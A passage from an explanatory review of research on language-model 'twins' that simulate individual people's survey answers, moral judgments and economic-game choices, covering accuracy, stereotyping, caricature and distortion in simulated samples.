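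In another test, GPT-5.4 mini had to pick which of four conversations came from the same person as a fifth. It was right for 65 of 147 people (44%) when given the full conversations and 75 (51%) when given the trained model's descriptions, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The descriptions seem to capture something personal, but their advantage over the full conversations is small. The personal traits here are habits of chatting, and it is not yet known whether the method would help predict opinions.

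### Training on different questions

Training a model on some questions would be more useful if it improved the model's predictions of people's answers to other questions. Peng and colleagues tested this with Centaur, a language model already trained on people's behavior in psychology experiments. Their twins performed worse when built on Centaur instead of GPT.

The training may still have helped. Centaur is built on a Llama model, which may be weaker than GPT, and Peng and colleagues mention their formatting and the unfamiliar studies as other possible causes of the result. A fairer test would compare Centaur with the same Llama model before its psychology training.

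Still, there is little evidence elsewhere that training on other questions helps. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers didn't help in the new studies. Park and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen on the GSS alone, and it scored 75.3% on the GSS, compared with 75.2% for the version also trained on the personality test, the games and the experiments. They warn that fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks outside its training data, and they expect that a model would need much broader data to predict people well in general.

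### Choosing between prompting and training

Training makes sense if a few hundred people have answered the exact question to be predicted, along with the same background questions as the people whose answers are missing. The obvious use is filling gaps in a survey. Kim and Lee suggest that a pollster with room for ten questions per person could write twenty, give each respondent ten of them, and predict the other ten. If the background information is mostly answers to fixed questions, decision trees are a reasonable starting point because they take little computing power. If it includes interviews, fine-tuning a language model is the better choice.

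Prompting is the practical option for a new question or one whose wording is still changing. It is also the safer choice with fewer than about 100 answers, since trees trained on 50 people barely beat guessing the most common answer on the GSS. With 200 or 300 answers, it is hard to know in advance which method will predict better, so a researcher can set some answers aside, test both methods on them, and keep the better one.

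## Predicting moral judgments and choices with real stakes

Twins have done best on opinion questions, such as whether sex before marriage is wrong or how much confidence someone has in Congress. But general opinions don't determine how a person will judge a particular case, and people risk nothing by stating them. An agent that negotiates or decides on someone's behalf would also have to predict that person's judgments and choices, and so far language models have been much worse at this.

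### Who gets the kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested whether language models can learn one person's moral judgments from that person's earlier decisions. They used data on 132 people who had each made 40 decisions about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. The patients differed in attributes such as age and drinking habits. These attributes were random, so everyone judged a different set of cases.

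The researchers showed a model 20 of a person's decisions and asked it to predict the other 20 by answering as that person. They compared this with the same model's predictions without any of the person's decisions. They also fitted a small decision tree and a small neural network to each person separately, using the same 20 decisions. The test had two versions, one with only the two patients as options and one that added an option for indecision, such as flipping a coin.

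| Predictor | Two options, no earlier decisions | Two options, 20 earlier decisions | With indecision, no earlier decisions | With indecision, 20 earlier decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3% | 57.5% | 45.9% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% | 51.6% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% | 47.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 51.0% | 40.6% | 42.8% |
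| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2% | 58.0% | 44.5% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% | 48.2% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% | 46.6% | 47.4% |
| Decision tree | | 76.6% | | 71.1% |
| Neural network | | 82.4% | | 76.1% |

With two options, the eight language models averaged 58.6% accuracy without the earlier decisions and 58.4% with them. Four improved and four got worse. The neural network beat the best language model by 18 percentage points, although it was trained on only 20 examples and had no prior information about kidneys or ethics.

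Some of the network's accuracy probably comes from preferences that most people share, such as favoring younger patients and lighter drinkers. Dickerson and colleagues did not test how well a program fitted to other people's decisions would predict a given person's, so their results don't show how much of the 82.4% is specific to the individual. But learning even just the shared preferences from the 20 examples should have improved a language model's predictions, and with two options the eight models did not improve on average.

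In a separate set of 14 fixed cases, the language models' own preferences mostly matched the majority's on age and drinking, but Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favor the patient with fewer dependents, while people favored the one with more. Describing the second patient first changed which patient Claude 3.5 Haiku favored in 36% of the cases.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences did not change in that test, and it was the only model that clearly did better with the earlier decisions, by 5.7 points with two options and 7.1 when indecision was also an option. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so a current model might do considerably better. The study did not retest participants, so we don't know how consistently they would have repeated their decisions.

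### Matching the average moral judgment

Models appear much more accurate when researchers compare only average judgments. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated the physician's moral character and motives. Five language models did the same, using demographic profiles that matched each group's makeup but did not represent particular people.

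For the smaller group, people's and models' average character ratings across the four versions of the story correlated at 0.90 to 0.95. But with only four averages, the correlation can be high even when a model makes a large error. The small model Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though, unlike people, it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost identically.

The models' ratings of the physician's motives also differed from people's. On a six-point scale, people rated the physician's wish to help others about the same whether the physician reported the fraud or stayed silent. The models' ratings of this motive were 0.65 to 3.52 points higher when the physician reported it. People also rated the physician's hostility toward colleagues 0.66 points higher after a report, while the models' ratings of hostility changed little or inconsistently. A model can therefore match people in rating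 an act as good and still rate the person's motives much more favorably than people do.

The mega-study of 19 new experiments by Peng and colleagues found a similar leniency in twins of real people. Participants harshly judged political donors who gave to both parties, especially if the donors seemed to be acting out of self-interest. Their twins were less harsh and sometimes approved.

In another of the 19 studies, people and their twins rated how much various online advertising practices violate privacy. The average ratings from both groups put the practices in much the same order, so a regulator could have used the twins to learn which practices people object to most. But there was almost no correlation between an individual's ratings and those of their twin, so the regulator could not have used the twins to identify which people object.

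### Five games for real money

The people Park and colleagues interviewed also played five economic games. They knew the researchers would pick one game at random and pay a bonus based on its result.

- **Dictator game:** a player divides $5 between themselves and another participant.
- **Trust game, first mover:** a player has $3 and decides how much to send to a second player, who receives three times that amount.
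- **Trust game, second mover:** the second player decides how much of the tripled money to send back.
- **Public goods game:** four players have $4 each and decide how much to put into a common pool. The pool doubles, and all four get an equal share no matter what they put in.
- **Prisoner's dilemma:** two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get $6 each if both cooperate and $4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $8 and the other player $2.

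The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each twin's choice was from the person's.

| Predictor | Average error | Correlation within each person, across games | Correlation across people, within each game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.39 | | |
| Sample average for everyone | 0.28 | | |
| Demographic twin | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Twin from self-description | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
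| Interview twin | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Survey twin | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Twin with interview and survey | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| The same people two weeks later | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

No twin was clearly more accurate than the sample average, and the differences in error between the five kinds of twins were small enough to be due to chance. The interview and survey answers that raised accuracy on the GSS by 12 points did not reduce errors here.

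More information about the person lowered the correlation across games, which depends mostly on knowing how people usually play. It slightly raised the correlation across people, but that correlation was still very low, at 0.11.

A subset of 200 participants made the same choice two weeks later only 53% of the time. This inconsistency explains only a small part of the twins' weak predictions, because correcting the interview twins' correlation for noise raises it only to 0.19.

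### More rational than people

Peng and colleagues use the term hyper-rationality for twins' tendency to give better-informed and more rational answers than people do. The clearest examples are factual questions. Their twins had nearly perfect knowledge of fees and surcharges, while the people they modeled did not. The twins also knew more about how recommendation algorithms work, and more often said they chose what to watch or click on based on how it would affect future recommendations. The prompt had told the model to account for human cognitive limitations, uncertainty and biases, but the model still didn't answer like someone who lacked this knowledge.

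Park and colleagues looked for the same tendency in the economic games. For each game, they worked out which choice would earn a player the most, given how the other participants actually played:

- Dictators and second movers earn the most by keeping everything.
- First movers should send everything. Second movers returned 47% of the tripled money on average, so each dollar sent brought back about $1.41.
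- In the public goods game, players should contribute nothing, because each dollar they put in returns only 50 cents to them.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, they should defect.

For each game, the researchers then measured how much closer the twins' average choice was to the most profitable choice than the participants' average was, counting the game as zero if the twins' average was further away. The average score over the five games was 0.042 for demographic twins and 0.043 for twins with both the interview and survey answers. It was 0.013 for the participants themselves when they played again two weeks later. Adding the interview and survey answers therefore didn't reduce the twins' hyper-rationality.

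However, the score comes almost entirely from one game. In the public goods game, participants contributed 74% of their money and the twins with both sources contributed 56%. Averaged over five games, that difference of 0.18 contributes 0.036 of the total 0.043. In two other games, the twins were less rational than people by this standard. They sent 52% of their money in the trust game, where participants sent 68% and sending more would have earned more money. They also cooperated slightly more often than participants did in the prisoner's dilemma.

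The generic model's own choices explain these results better. It sent half its money in the trust game, contributed half in the public goods game and always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. In the first two games, all the twins stayed close to those choices on average, whatever information they had. The model seems to default to the same moderate answer for everyone rather than calculate its best move.

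Personal information can move twins away from the generic model's choice, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. Demographic twins cooperated 98% of the time, twins with both sources 70%, and the participants themselves 64%. Twins with both sources cooperated about as often as people did, but the correlation between their choices and those of their own counterparts was only 0.04, so a twin's choice was almost no help in predicting what its person would do.

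#### One answer for everyone

Park and colleagues fine-tuned language models on other participants' choices. The model fine-tuned with interviews and survey answers had an average error of 0.24, less than any prompted twin, but it achieved this by predicting the same answers for nearly everyone. It predicted that participants would send 90% of the money in the trust game and contribute 90% in the public goods game, well above what they did. The version fine-tuned with demographics had an error of 0.25 and predicted that every participant would send everything in the trust game.

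Predicting the same extreme answer for everyone can give a low average error when many people choose that answer. Suppose three players send all their money, one sends half and one sends nothing. The average amount sent is 70%, and predicting it for everyone gives an average error of 36 percentage points. Predicting that everyone sends everything gives an average error of 30 points. A model that learns to give the most likely answer can therefore score well even though it overstates the players' generosity and misses the differences between them.

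### Famous experiments and new ones

In one of the best-known experiments on bias, Peng and colleagues found that twins were more prone to bias than people. This is the opposite of what we would expect if twins were hyper-rational.

The experiment concerns the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the option they already have. A 2003 paper in *Science*, "Do Defaults Save Lives?", made it famous with a question about organ donation, in which people are either donors unless they opt out or non-donors unless they opt in. The researchers ran a version of this experiment and another about green energy, in which participants either had a green electricity plan by default or had to switch to it. They also tested two effects on choices between products. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than an existing one makes the existing one more popular. In the compromise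 effect, an option becomes more popular when it falls between two extremes.

| Experiment | Did people show the effect? | Did their twins? |
|---|---|---|
| Default effect, organ donation | No | Yes, strongly |
| Default effect, green energy | Yes | No |
| Attraction effect | Yes | No |
| Compromise effect | No | No |
| Thinking about accuracy before sharing headlines | No clear effect | Yes |

If the model had read about the organ donation experiment, it could have reproduced the published default effect without predicting anything about these participants. Peng and colleagues call this leakage, and it would also explain why the twins matched the findings of earlier research on headlines when people did not. Good imitation and excessive rationality are hard to reconcile with the results of the two default experiments, because twins that imitated their counterparts would have shown the default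 effect for green energy but not for organ donation, and perfectly rational twins would have shown it for neither.

Leakage doesn't fully explain these results, because the twins didn't show the attraction effect, which has been in the research literature since 1982. Perhaps twins show an effect only when the model was trained on the particular question, and not just on descriptions of the effect. The green energy question was less famous than the organ donation question but not entirely new, since a 2008 paper had covered "green defaults". The two default experiments also differ in more than their fame. A cleaner test would keep the structure of the organ donation question and change its topic and wording step by step, to see when the twins stop showing the effect.

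Leakage is a particular problem for validation because researchers often check new methods on classic experiments, whose results are already known. A language model's success on a classic experiment may be little evidence that it will predict the next one. In this study, a model that reproduced the classic result would even have been wrong about the participants, who did not show it.

### Why choices are harder to predict

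One possible explanation is that what people say about themselves reveals little about how they act when money is at stake. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture people's stated values but not how particular incentives override them. They cite research in which concern for reputation increased generosity more among relatively selfish people than among generous ones. Someone's account of their values might not show which group they belong to.

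The fine-tuned models offer some support for this. They were trained on hundreds of other participants' choices in the same games, yet adding interviews and survey answers to demographics reduced the error only from 0.25 to 0.24. If the self-reports contained much usable information about how people play the games, training should have helped the model find it. This evidence is limited because a model that predicts the same answer for nearly everyone may have missed weaker patterns. The games also differ from opinion questions in ways other than payment. To isolate the effect of incentives, researchers would have to ask people to play the same games without payment and compare how well twins predict the two sets of choices.

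The model's inability to set aside what it knows is a good explanation for the results on the factual questions and probably on organ donation. It doesn't fit the kidney decisions, since no fact settles whether age should matter more than drinking. It also does little to explain why twins in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated at roughly the right rate overall but were poor predictors of which people cooperated.

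The twins may have done poorly in the games because they had no record of what their counterparts had done with money in similar situations. Park and colleagues propose adding data on observed behavior, such as a record of everyday computer use, or answers to a short questionnaire in which people divide hypothetical sums between themselves and others.

The kidney test suggests that a person's past choices would be useful, but that putting them in the prompt may not be enough. Most of the language models gained little or nothing from seeing 20 past decisions of the same kind, while the programs fitted to each person did well. Language models are suited to inferring one opinion from a related one, such as distrust of Congress, but estimating from 20 comparisons how much weight someone gives to age and drinking is closer to ordinary statistics. Until a newer model does well on the same test,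 a small program fitted to the person is the better option for predicting repeated choices of one kind.

### The answer a person gave

All of these studies score a twin against the answer a person gave, which may differ from the answer they would give after reflection. Someone might choose the younger patient in ten seconds, then change their mind after hearing the case for the older one. A twin that predicted the considered judgment would lose points. Repeating the question two weeks later doesn't solve this, because it measures how consistently people answer rather than whether they have thought further.

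Knowing more and making fewer mistakes than its person doesn't make a twin a guide to what that person would think on reflection. The generous view of whistleblowers and the habit of sending half the money came from the models, and these studies give no evidence that people would adopt either after more thought. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more promising as well-informed advisors than as copies of people.

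The mega-study also provides a small piece of evidence that twins change their attitudes less than people do when prompted to consider the other side of an issue. A twin could therefore match someone's first answer but not the one they would give after considering both sides. To test this directly, researchers would have to give people time and good arguments on both sides, ask them again, and score the twins against the later answer.

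## Checking whether a twin follows the person or a stereotype

In the trust game, twins sent about half their money whoever they represented, because the generic model does the same. A twin can also fail to follow the person by answering as a typical member of the person's group would.

Take Ruth, an imaginary 70-year-old conservative, and three yes/no questions.

| Question | Ruth | Generic model | Demographic twin | If Ruth's full twin is wrong, it matches |
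|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should marijuana be legal? | Yes | Yes | No | The demographic twin |
| Should courts be harsher on criminals? | Yes | No | Yes | The generic model |
| Can most people be trusted? | No | Yes | Yes | Both |

A wrong answer about marijuana would suggest that the twin was following a stereotype, and a wrong answer about the courts would suggest that it had fallen back on the model's usual answer. The question about trust doesn't help distinguish between these explanations. Since a twin can also be wrong for other reasons, researchers need many answers. They run the full twin, the demographic twin and the generic model on the same questions, then check whether the full twin's answers are closest to the person's, the demographic twin's or the generic model's.

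### Moving without getting closer

Peng and colleagues did this for their 19 new studies. They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between the full twins' answers and each of the others.

| Full twins compared with | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Demographic twins | 0.132 |
| Generic model | 0.175 |
| The people themselves | 0.252 |

The full twins' answers were closer to the generic model's answers than to those of the people they were meant to simulate, and closest of all to the demographic twins' answers. Peng and colleagues treat the generic model's answer as a starting guess that information about the person should change. On this view, the information changed the guess too little, and mostly in the direction expected from demographics.

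The generic model's answers were 0.266 away from people's. Using a person's full record changed the model's answers by 0.175 on average but brought them only 0.014 closer to the person's. The demographic twins' answers were 0.254 away, and adding hundreds of the person's answers changed a twin's answers by 0.132 but brought them only 0.002 closer. Some of this change was random, and the rest helped rank people but hardly reduced the average error.

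If a full-record twin's answers are close to the demographic twin's, that is only indirect evidence of stereotyping. Both twins run on the same model, and the full record includes the same 14 demographic facts. They could give the same answer because the model misread the question both times, or because demographics were the most relevant information it had. A more direct test would change only the demographic facts in a full record, like the experiment that put the wrong country in European backstories. If the answers changed a lot, the twin would be relying on the person's demographic group.

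### The opposite result on the GSS

Park and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on the GSS and got a more encouraging result. Their demographic twins matched the generic model on 75% of answers and the person on 61%. Twins given both the interview and the survey answers matched the generic model on 64% and the person on 73%.

The table shows how many percentage points more often each twin agreed with the person than with the generic model or the demographic twin. Negative numbers mean the twin was closer to the model's usual answer or to the stereotype.

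| Answers from | Person rather than generic model | Person rather than demographic twin |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic twin | −14 | |
| Twin from self-description | −20 | −16 |
| Survey twin | +3 | −2 |
| Interview twin | +4 | −3 |
| Twin with interview and survey | +10 | +4 |
| The same people two weeks later | +23 | +19 |

Twins built from a self-description did worst in both columns. They favored the demographic twin's answer over the person's by 15.6 points, even though the description was in the person's own words. Twins with both sources instead favored the person's answer by 3.6 points, with a margin of error from 1.1 to 6.1, well below the 19 points for people's own second answers.

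People often give the same answer as the generic model, so a twin that agrees with it isn't always wrong. The answers where a twin departs from the generic model are more revealing. Twins with both sources departed from it 36% of the time, and 67% of those departures matched the person, compared with only 49% of the demographic twins' departures. When twins with both sources kept the generic answer, they were right about three quarters of the time.

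The self-description twins look even worse on the same check. When their answers differed from the demographic twin's, they matched the person's 39% of the time, while the demographic twin's answers matched 42% of the time. For twins with both sources, the figures were 64% and about 25%.

### How far the two studies can be compared

The numbers aren't comparable, because Park and colleagues counted exact matches and Peng and colleagues measured distances. The mega-study's demographic twins also had more attributes. They therefore shared more information with the full twins and should resemble them more, even if neither kind relies on stereotypes.

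The direction of the results is easier to compare. The survey twin is the closest match for the mega-study's twins because it also had only questionnaire answers to work from. On the GSS, its answers leaned toward the person over the generic model by only 3 points, and toward the demographic twin over the person by 2. Much of the contrast between the studies therefore comes from comparing twins built from two sources with twins built from one.

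People's inconsistency also affects these tests, because it lowers a twin's agreement with the person but not with another twin. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the stereotype test using only the answers that people gave both times. The survey twins and the interview twins then each agreed with the person 1.5 points more than with the stereotype, and the twins with both sources agreed with the person 7.6 points more. The self-description twins still agreed with the stereotype 12.1 points more than with the person.

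The mega-study has no retest, so the same correction isn't possible, but inconsistency probably isn't the main reason for its result. As with accuracy, the more likely reason is that the twins had less relevant information for the new studies than for the GSS. Without relevant information about Ruth, a model has to base its predictions mostly on generalizations about people, or about conservatives.

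### Where the stereotypes come from

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, trace the misportrayal to how models learn. Most text online doesn't mention its author's race, gender or disability, and when a text does name a group, an outsider may well have written it. A model asked to answer as a blind person therefore draws partly on what sighted people write about blindness.

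One study of 3,200 Americans and 16 identities tested whether language models playing a member of a group answer more like actual members or like outsiders imagining them. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models, including GPT-4, answered the same questions in the role of a group member. The researchers then compared the models' answers with both sets of human answers, using six measures of similarity.

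Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each group on the question of what life is like for its members in America. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of them for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The result for white people may arise because they rarely mention their own race, so much of the text about whiteness comes from others. On political questions, the models resembled outsiders in most comparisons for women and Generation Z too, but not for white people. The effect did not appear when the models judged whether a message was toxic, a task on which the groups' own answers hardly differed.

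A model's portrayal of a group can reflect an outsider's crude view of it. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

Wang and colleagues also found that models flatten groups, making their members too similar. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, and the most likely answer for a group is the same each time. In 100 replies to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only about three of the five possible positions. When the models wrote as non-binary people, they often described how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns. Real participants reported more varied experiences, and one of them uses both "he" and "they".

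Two simple remedies helped only partly. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually made the answers more like those of Black participants, probably because names appear next to people's own writing more often than racial labels do. Names helped less with white identities. Raising the temperature made GPT-4's answers more varied, but it began producing gibberish before its answers became as varied as people's.

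These models date from 2023, and the researchers limit their argument to training on the likelihood of online text. Developers now add a lot of other training. None of the prompts described a real individual. But the demographic twins on the GSS used a far newer model and still gave answers close to that model's usual ones, so better models have not eliminated the problem.

#### Measuring caricature

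The earlier study *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as a simulation that is recognizable as its subject and exaggerates what makes the subject recognizable. By this definition, a simulated conservative is a caricature if it turns a question about computers into a speech about conservatism, but not if its views on taxes merely differ from the average person's.

To measure this, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write forum posts in three ways: as a group member on a topic, as just "a person" on the same topic, and as a group member with no topic. They scored each set of posts by how far its wording leaned toward the group and away from the topic, then calculated:

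exaggeration = (group member on topic − person on topic) / (group member with no topic − person on topic)

If the three scores are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, exaggeration is (0.2 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.25. An exaggeration of 0 means the posts are as focused on the topic as an ordinary person's, and 1 means they are as unfocused as if they had no topic.

Across 15 kinds of people and 30 pairs of topics, exaggeration was highest for simulated posters who were non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern or conservative, and lowest for men and women. When the topic was computers and electronics, the simulated non-binary posters wrote about identity and activism. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones. This is mildly encouraging for surveys, because most survey questions are specific.

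The measure compares the model's posts only with other posts by the model, so it can't show whether real non-binary people would also bring up identity more often than others do. It also misses stereotypes that stay on topic. The women GPT-4 simulated scored low on caricature, yet when given no topic, one wrote a stereotypical post praising a new vacuum cleaner.

### Real differences, exaggerated

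Stereotypes about political groups often start from something true. Republicans and Democrats do differ on many questions, and a model that ignored this would predict worse. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) describes how such a difference can grow, with a formula from Bordalo and colleagues:

predicted Republican average = (1 + γ) × real Republican average − γ × real Democratic average

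Here γ (gamma) is the amount of exaggeration. Suppose Republicans average 5 and Democrats 3 on a seven-point scale. With γ = 0.5, the prediction for Republicans is 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 6. The same rule predicts 2 for Democrats, so a real gap of two points becomes a gap of four. If γ = 0 or the groups don't differ, the predictions equal the real averages.

Some exaggerations are much larger. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated answers with real ones from the GSS and the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Political views explained about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained 1.5% of the real variation and up to 67% of the simulated variation.

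Figures like these can rise even if the gap between groups stays the same. Suppose two equally large groups average 4 and 6, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 3. Group membership then explains 10% of the variation (1 / (1 + 9)). If a model gets both averages right but shrinks the standard deviation within each group to 0.75, membership explains 64% (1 / (1 + 0.56)). A wider gap between the averages can also raise the figure, so a researcher needs to check the averages and the spread within groups separately to tell why the figure rose.

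Either error in a twin does the most harm to people who are unlike their group. A stereotype produces a decent twin for a conservative with typical conservative views, but not for Ruth.

### Who gets a less accurate twin

Peng and colleagues trained decision trees to predict a twin's accuracy from the person's demographics. Twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

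On the GSS, Park and colleagues also found that every kind of twin was least accurate for people who hadn't finished high school and people in households with incomes under $10,000. But their interview and combined twins did worst for political moderates, the reverse of the mega-study's result. The mega-study's scoring may explain the difference, because it gives partial credit, which rewards twins for staying near the middle of a scale, where moderates may tend to answer.

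The next table shows the gap in GSS accuracy, in percentage points, between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups. The last column gives the same gap for people's own retest agreement.

| Groups compared by | Demographic twins | Interview twins | Survey twins | Twins with both | The same people two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 6.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
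| Political ideology | 7.9 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Race | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Gender | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Richer information clearly reduced the education gap and slightly reduced the income gap. The ideology gap shrank significantly for twins that had survey answers, but not for twins with only an interview. Small gaps deserve little weight because the best and worst of several groups will always differ somewhat by chance. When the researchers shuffled the group labels at random, gaps as large as the 2.7-point education gap were not unusual. The table also puts everyone with an income above $25,000 in one group, so it can't show whether twins do better for the rich than for the middle class.

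The gap by race instead doubled, from 1.8 points for demographic twins to 3.6 for interview twins, and the gap by religious attendance also widened. The interviews raised overall accuracy by nine points, far too much for accuracy to have fallen in any of the three racial groups. The demographic twins had a small gap by race partly because they predicted everyone poorly, so a small gap alone doesn't show that twins are accurate.

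If one group repeats 82% of its answers after two weeks and another repeats 77%, twins that represent both groups equally well will probably still be more accurate for the first. The groups with the least accurate twins were also those whose own answers changed the most, and with both sources the gaps in twin accuracy were no larger than the gaps in people's own retest consistency. The remaining gaps are therefore less likely to come from the model representing some groups better than others. Even so, a researcher would still get less reliable predictions for people with little schooling.

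Both a newer model and richer information seem to have helped with ideology. With the older GPT-4o, demographic twins were right 62.9% of the time for people who called themselves extremely liberal and only 48.9% of the time for conservatives. Adding the interview and the survey answers roughly halved the gap. (These are gaps in predicting individuals. The larger errors that Pew found for Republicans and Black adults concern the totals for whole groups.)

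### When the opinions are the model's own

A twin that falls back on the generic model also reproduces the opinions that model tends to express. In the mega-study, twins were more likely than the people they modeled to answer that others are fair and can be trusted. Their answers also expressed more willingness to pay taxes for better healthcare for everyone and more support for regulating fees and surcharges.

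Twins were also friendlier to technology than people were. They accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive. They also rated ideas as less creative because the ideas came from humans. Peng and colleagues suggest that such views could come from the training text, from training on human feedback, or from a developer's standing instructions to the model.

The researchers measured each difference between the twins and people, but they came up with the labels "pro-social" and "pro-technology" after seeing the results, as interpretations. Some findings fit these labels only loosely. For example, the twins reported using Netflix and TikTok less than people did, which is hard to reconcile with being "pro-technology".

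Park and colleagues checked for the pro-social shift with an index of three GSS questions on whether people are trustworthy, fair and helpful. The index runs from −1 to 1, and participants scored −0.16. Demographic twins scored 0.14 too high and twins with both sources scored 0.11 too high, so the extra information barely helped. Survey twins scored 0.28 too high. Only the interview twins were less trusting than the participants, by 0.08. Perhaps a two-hour account of someone's life, including its troubles, gave the model a darker picture than a questionnaire would, though nobody has tested this.

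None of these twins had noticeably more confidence in science than the participants did. This is weak evidence against a shift toward pro-technology views, because someone can trust scientists and still object to a hiring algorithm.

The twins showed little political bias. On 92 GSS questions related to ideology, demographic twins' answers were on average 0.03 standard deviations more liberal than people's, and those of twins with both sources were 0.01 more conservative. Self-description twins showed a larger bias, with answers 0.12 more liberal.

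An average near zero can hide large errors. If every liberal's twin were too liberal and every conservative's twin too conservative by the same amount, the errors would cancel and the average would show no lean. Calculating the shift separately for liberals and conservatives would reveal the exaggeration.

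## Checking what a whole sample of twins gets wrong

Many of the twins' errors lean toward the answer the model treats as typical. Because these errors share a direction, they don't average out, so they harm a poll more than errors that cancel would.

Samples of twins with the same accuracy can give different totals, depending on which people's answers they get wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 people answer Yes to a question and 30 answer No, and 86 of the 100 twins are right. If seven of the wrong twins belong to people who answered Yes and seven to people who answered No, the errors cancel and the twins also split 70 to 30. But if all 14 belong to people who answered No, the twins split 84 to 16, and the minority is nearly halved.

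If three unrelated questions each split people 70 to 30, about 27 people in a thousand will be in the minority on all three (0.3³). With errors of the second kind, only about 4 twins in a thousand will be (0.16³). The sample of twins therefore has far fewer unusual combinations of opinions than the real sample, even though no single twin looks badly wrong.

### Why the best guesses make a poor sample

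A model can make errors like these even when it predicts individuals as well as its information allows. Suppose its only information is that 100 people are conservatives and that 70% of conservatives favor some policy. Predicting Yes for everyone gets the most individuals right, 70 of them, but produces a sample with 100% support. Predicting No for 30 people chosen at random would match the true level of support, but would get only about 58 individuals right. So the twins that predict individuals best can form the less realistic sample. This conflict fades only as the model gets information that helps identify the 30 people who would answer No.

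Twins' answers usually vary too little. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) notes that in the mega-study of 19 new experiments, twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's for 154 of 164 outcomes.

A normal spread doesn't prove that a sample is good either, because random noise also adds spread. Park and colleagues found that the answers of demographic twins running on the older GPT-4o had 94% of people's spread, compared with 70% for the same kind of twin on Claude Opus 5.5. But the GPT-4o twins were less accurate, and that model's answers changed more between runs. In a repeat test, GPT-4o interview twins gave the same GSS answer only 79% of the time.

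### Seven measures of distortion

Park and colleagues used one sample of 1,052 people to measure the distortions that earlier studies had reported. The first six rows of the table come from GSS questions, and the last row comes from five experiments.

| Measure | Definition | Demographic twins | Twins with interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | Distance between the twins' average answer and people's, in standard deviations of people's answers | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
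| Spread of answers | Standard deviation of the twins' answers divided by people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Distribution distance | Average number of steps along the answer options that the twins' answers would have to move to match people's distribution | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Correlation between questions | Average strength of the correlation between two questions, ignoring its sign | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
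| Share on one dimension | Share of the variation in all answers that one underlying scale can account for | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Ideological sorting | Average strength of the correlation between an attitude and the person's ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Inflated effects | Twins' effect size divided by people's, median of five experiments | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The first three measures can disagree. If people split 20/60/20 over three ordered options and twins split 10/80/10, the averages are identical, so mean bias is 0. But the distribution distance is 0.2, because a tenth of the twins would have to move one step down and another tenth one step up to match the people's split.

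The researchers compared kinds of twins by how much of the gap between demographic twins and people the extra information closed. For spread, this share is (0.87 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 57%. The interview and survey answers together closed between 46% and 64% of the gap on these seven measures. An eighth measure, hyper-rationality in the economic games, did not improve. The median share closed over all eight was 53.5%, compared with 42% for interviews alone and 40% for survey answers alone.

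Fine-tuning closes more of the gap. The open model trained on other participants' interviews, survey answers and target answers closed a median of 69% of it, although the training never targeted the distortions. The same training with only demographics closed 28%.

All of these twins were worse than an old survey at estimating what share of participants gave each answer. Park and colleagues compared their participants' answers with the public 2022 GSS on 132 shared questions. About 7% of the GSS answers would have to change to match the participants' distributions, compared with 11% for twins with both sources and 24% for demographic twins. The GSS results are the better source for someone who only wants these shares for a question the GSS has already asked.

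### When every opinion follows from ideology

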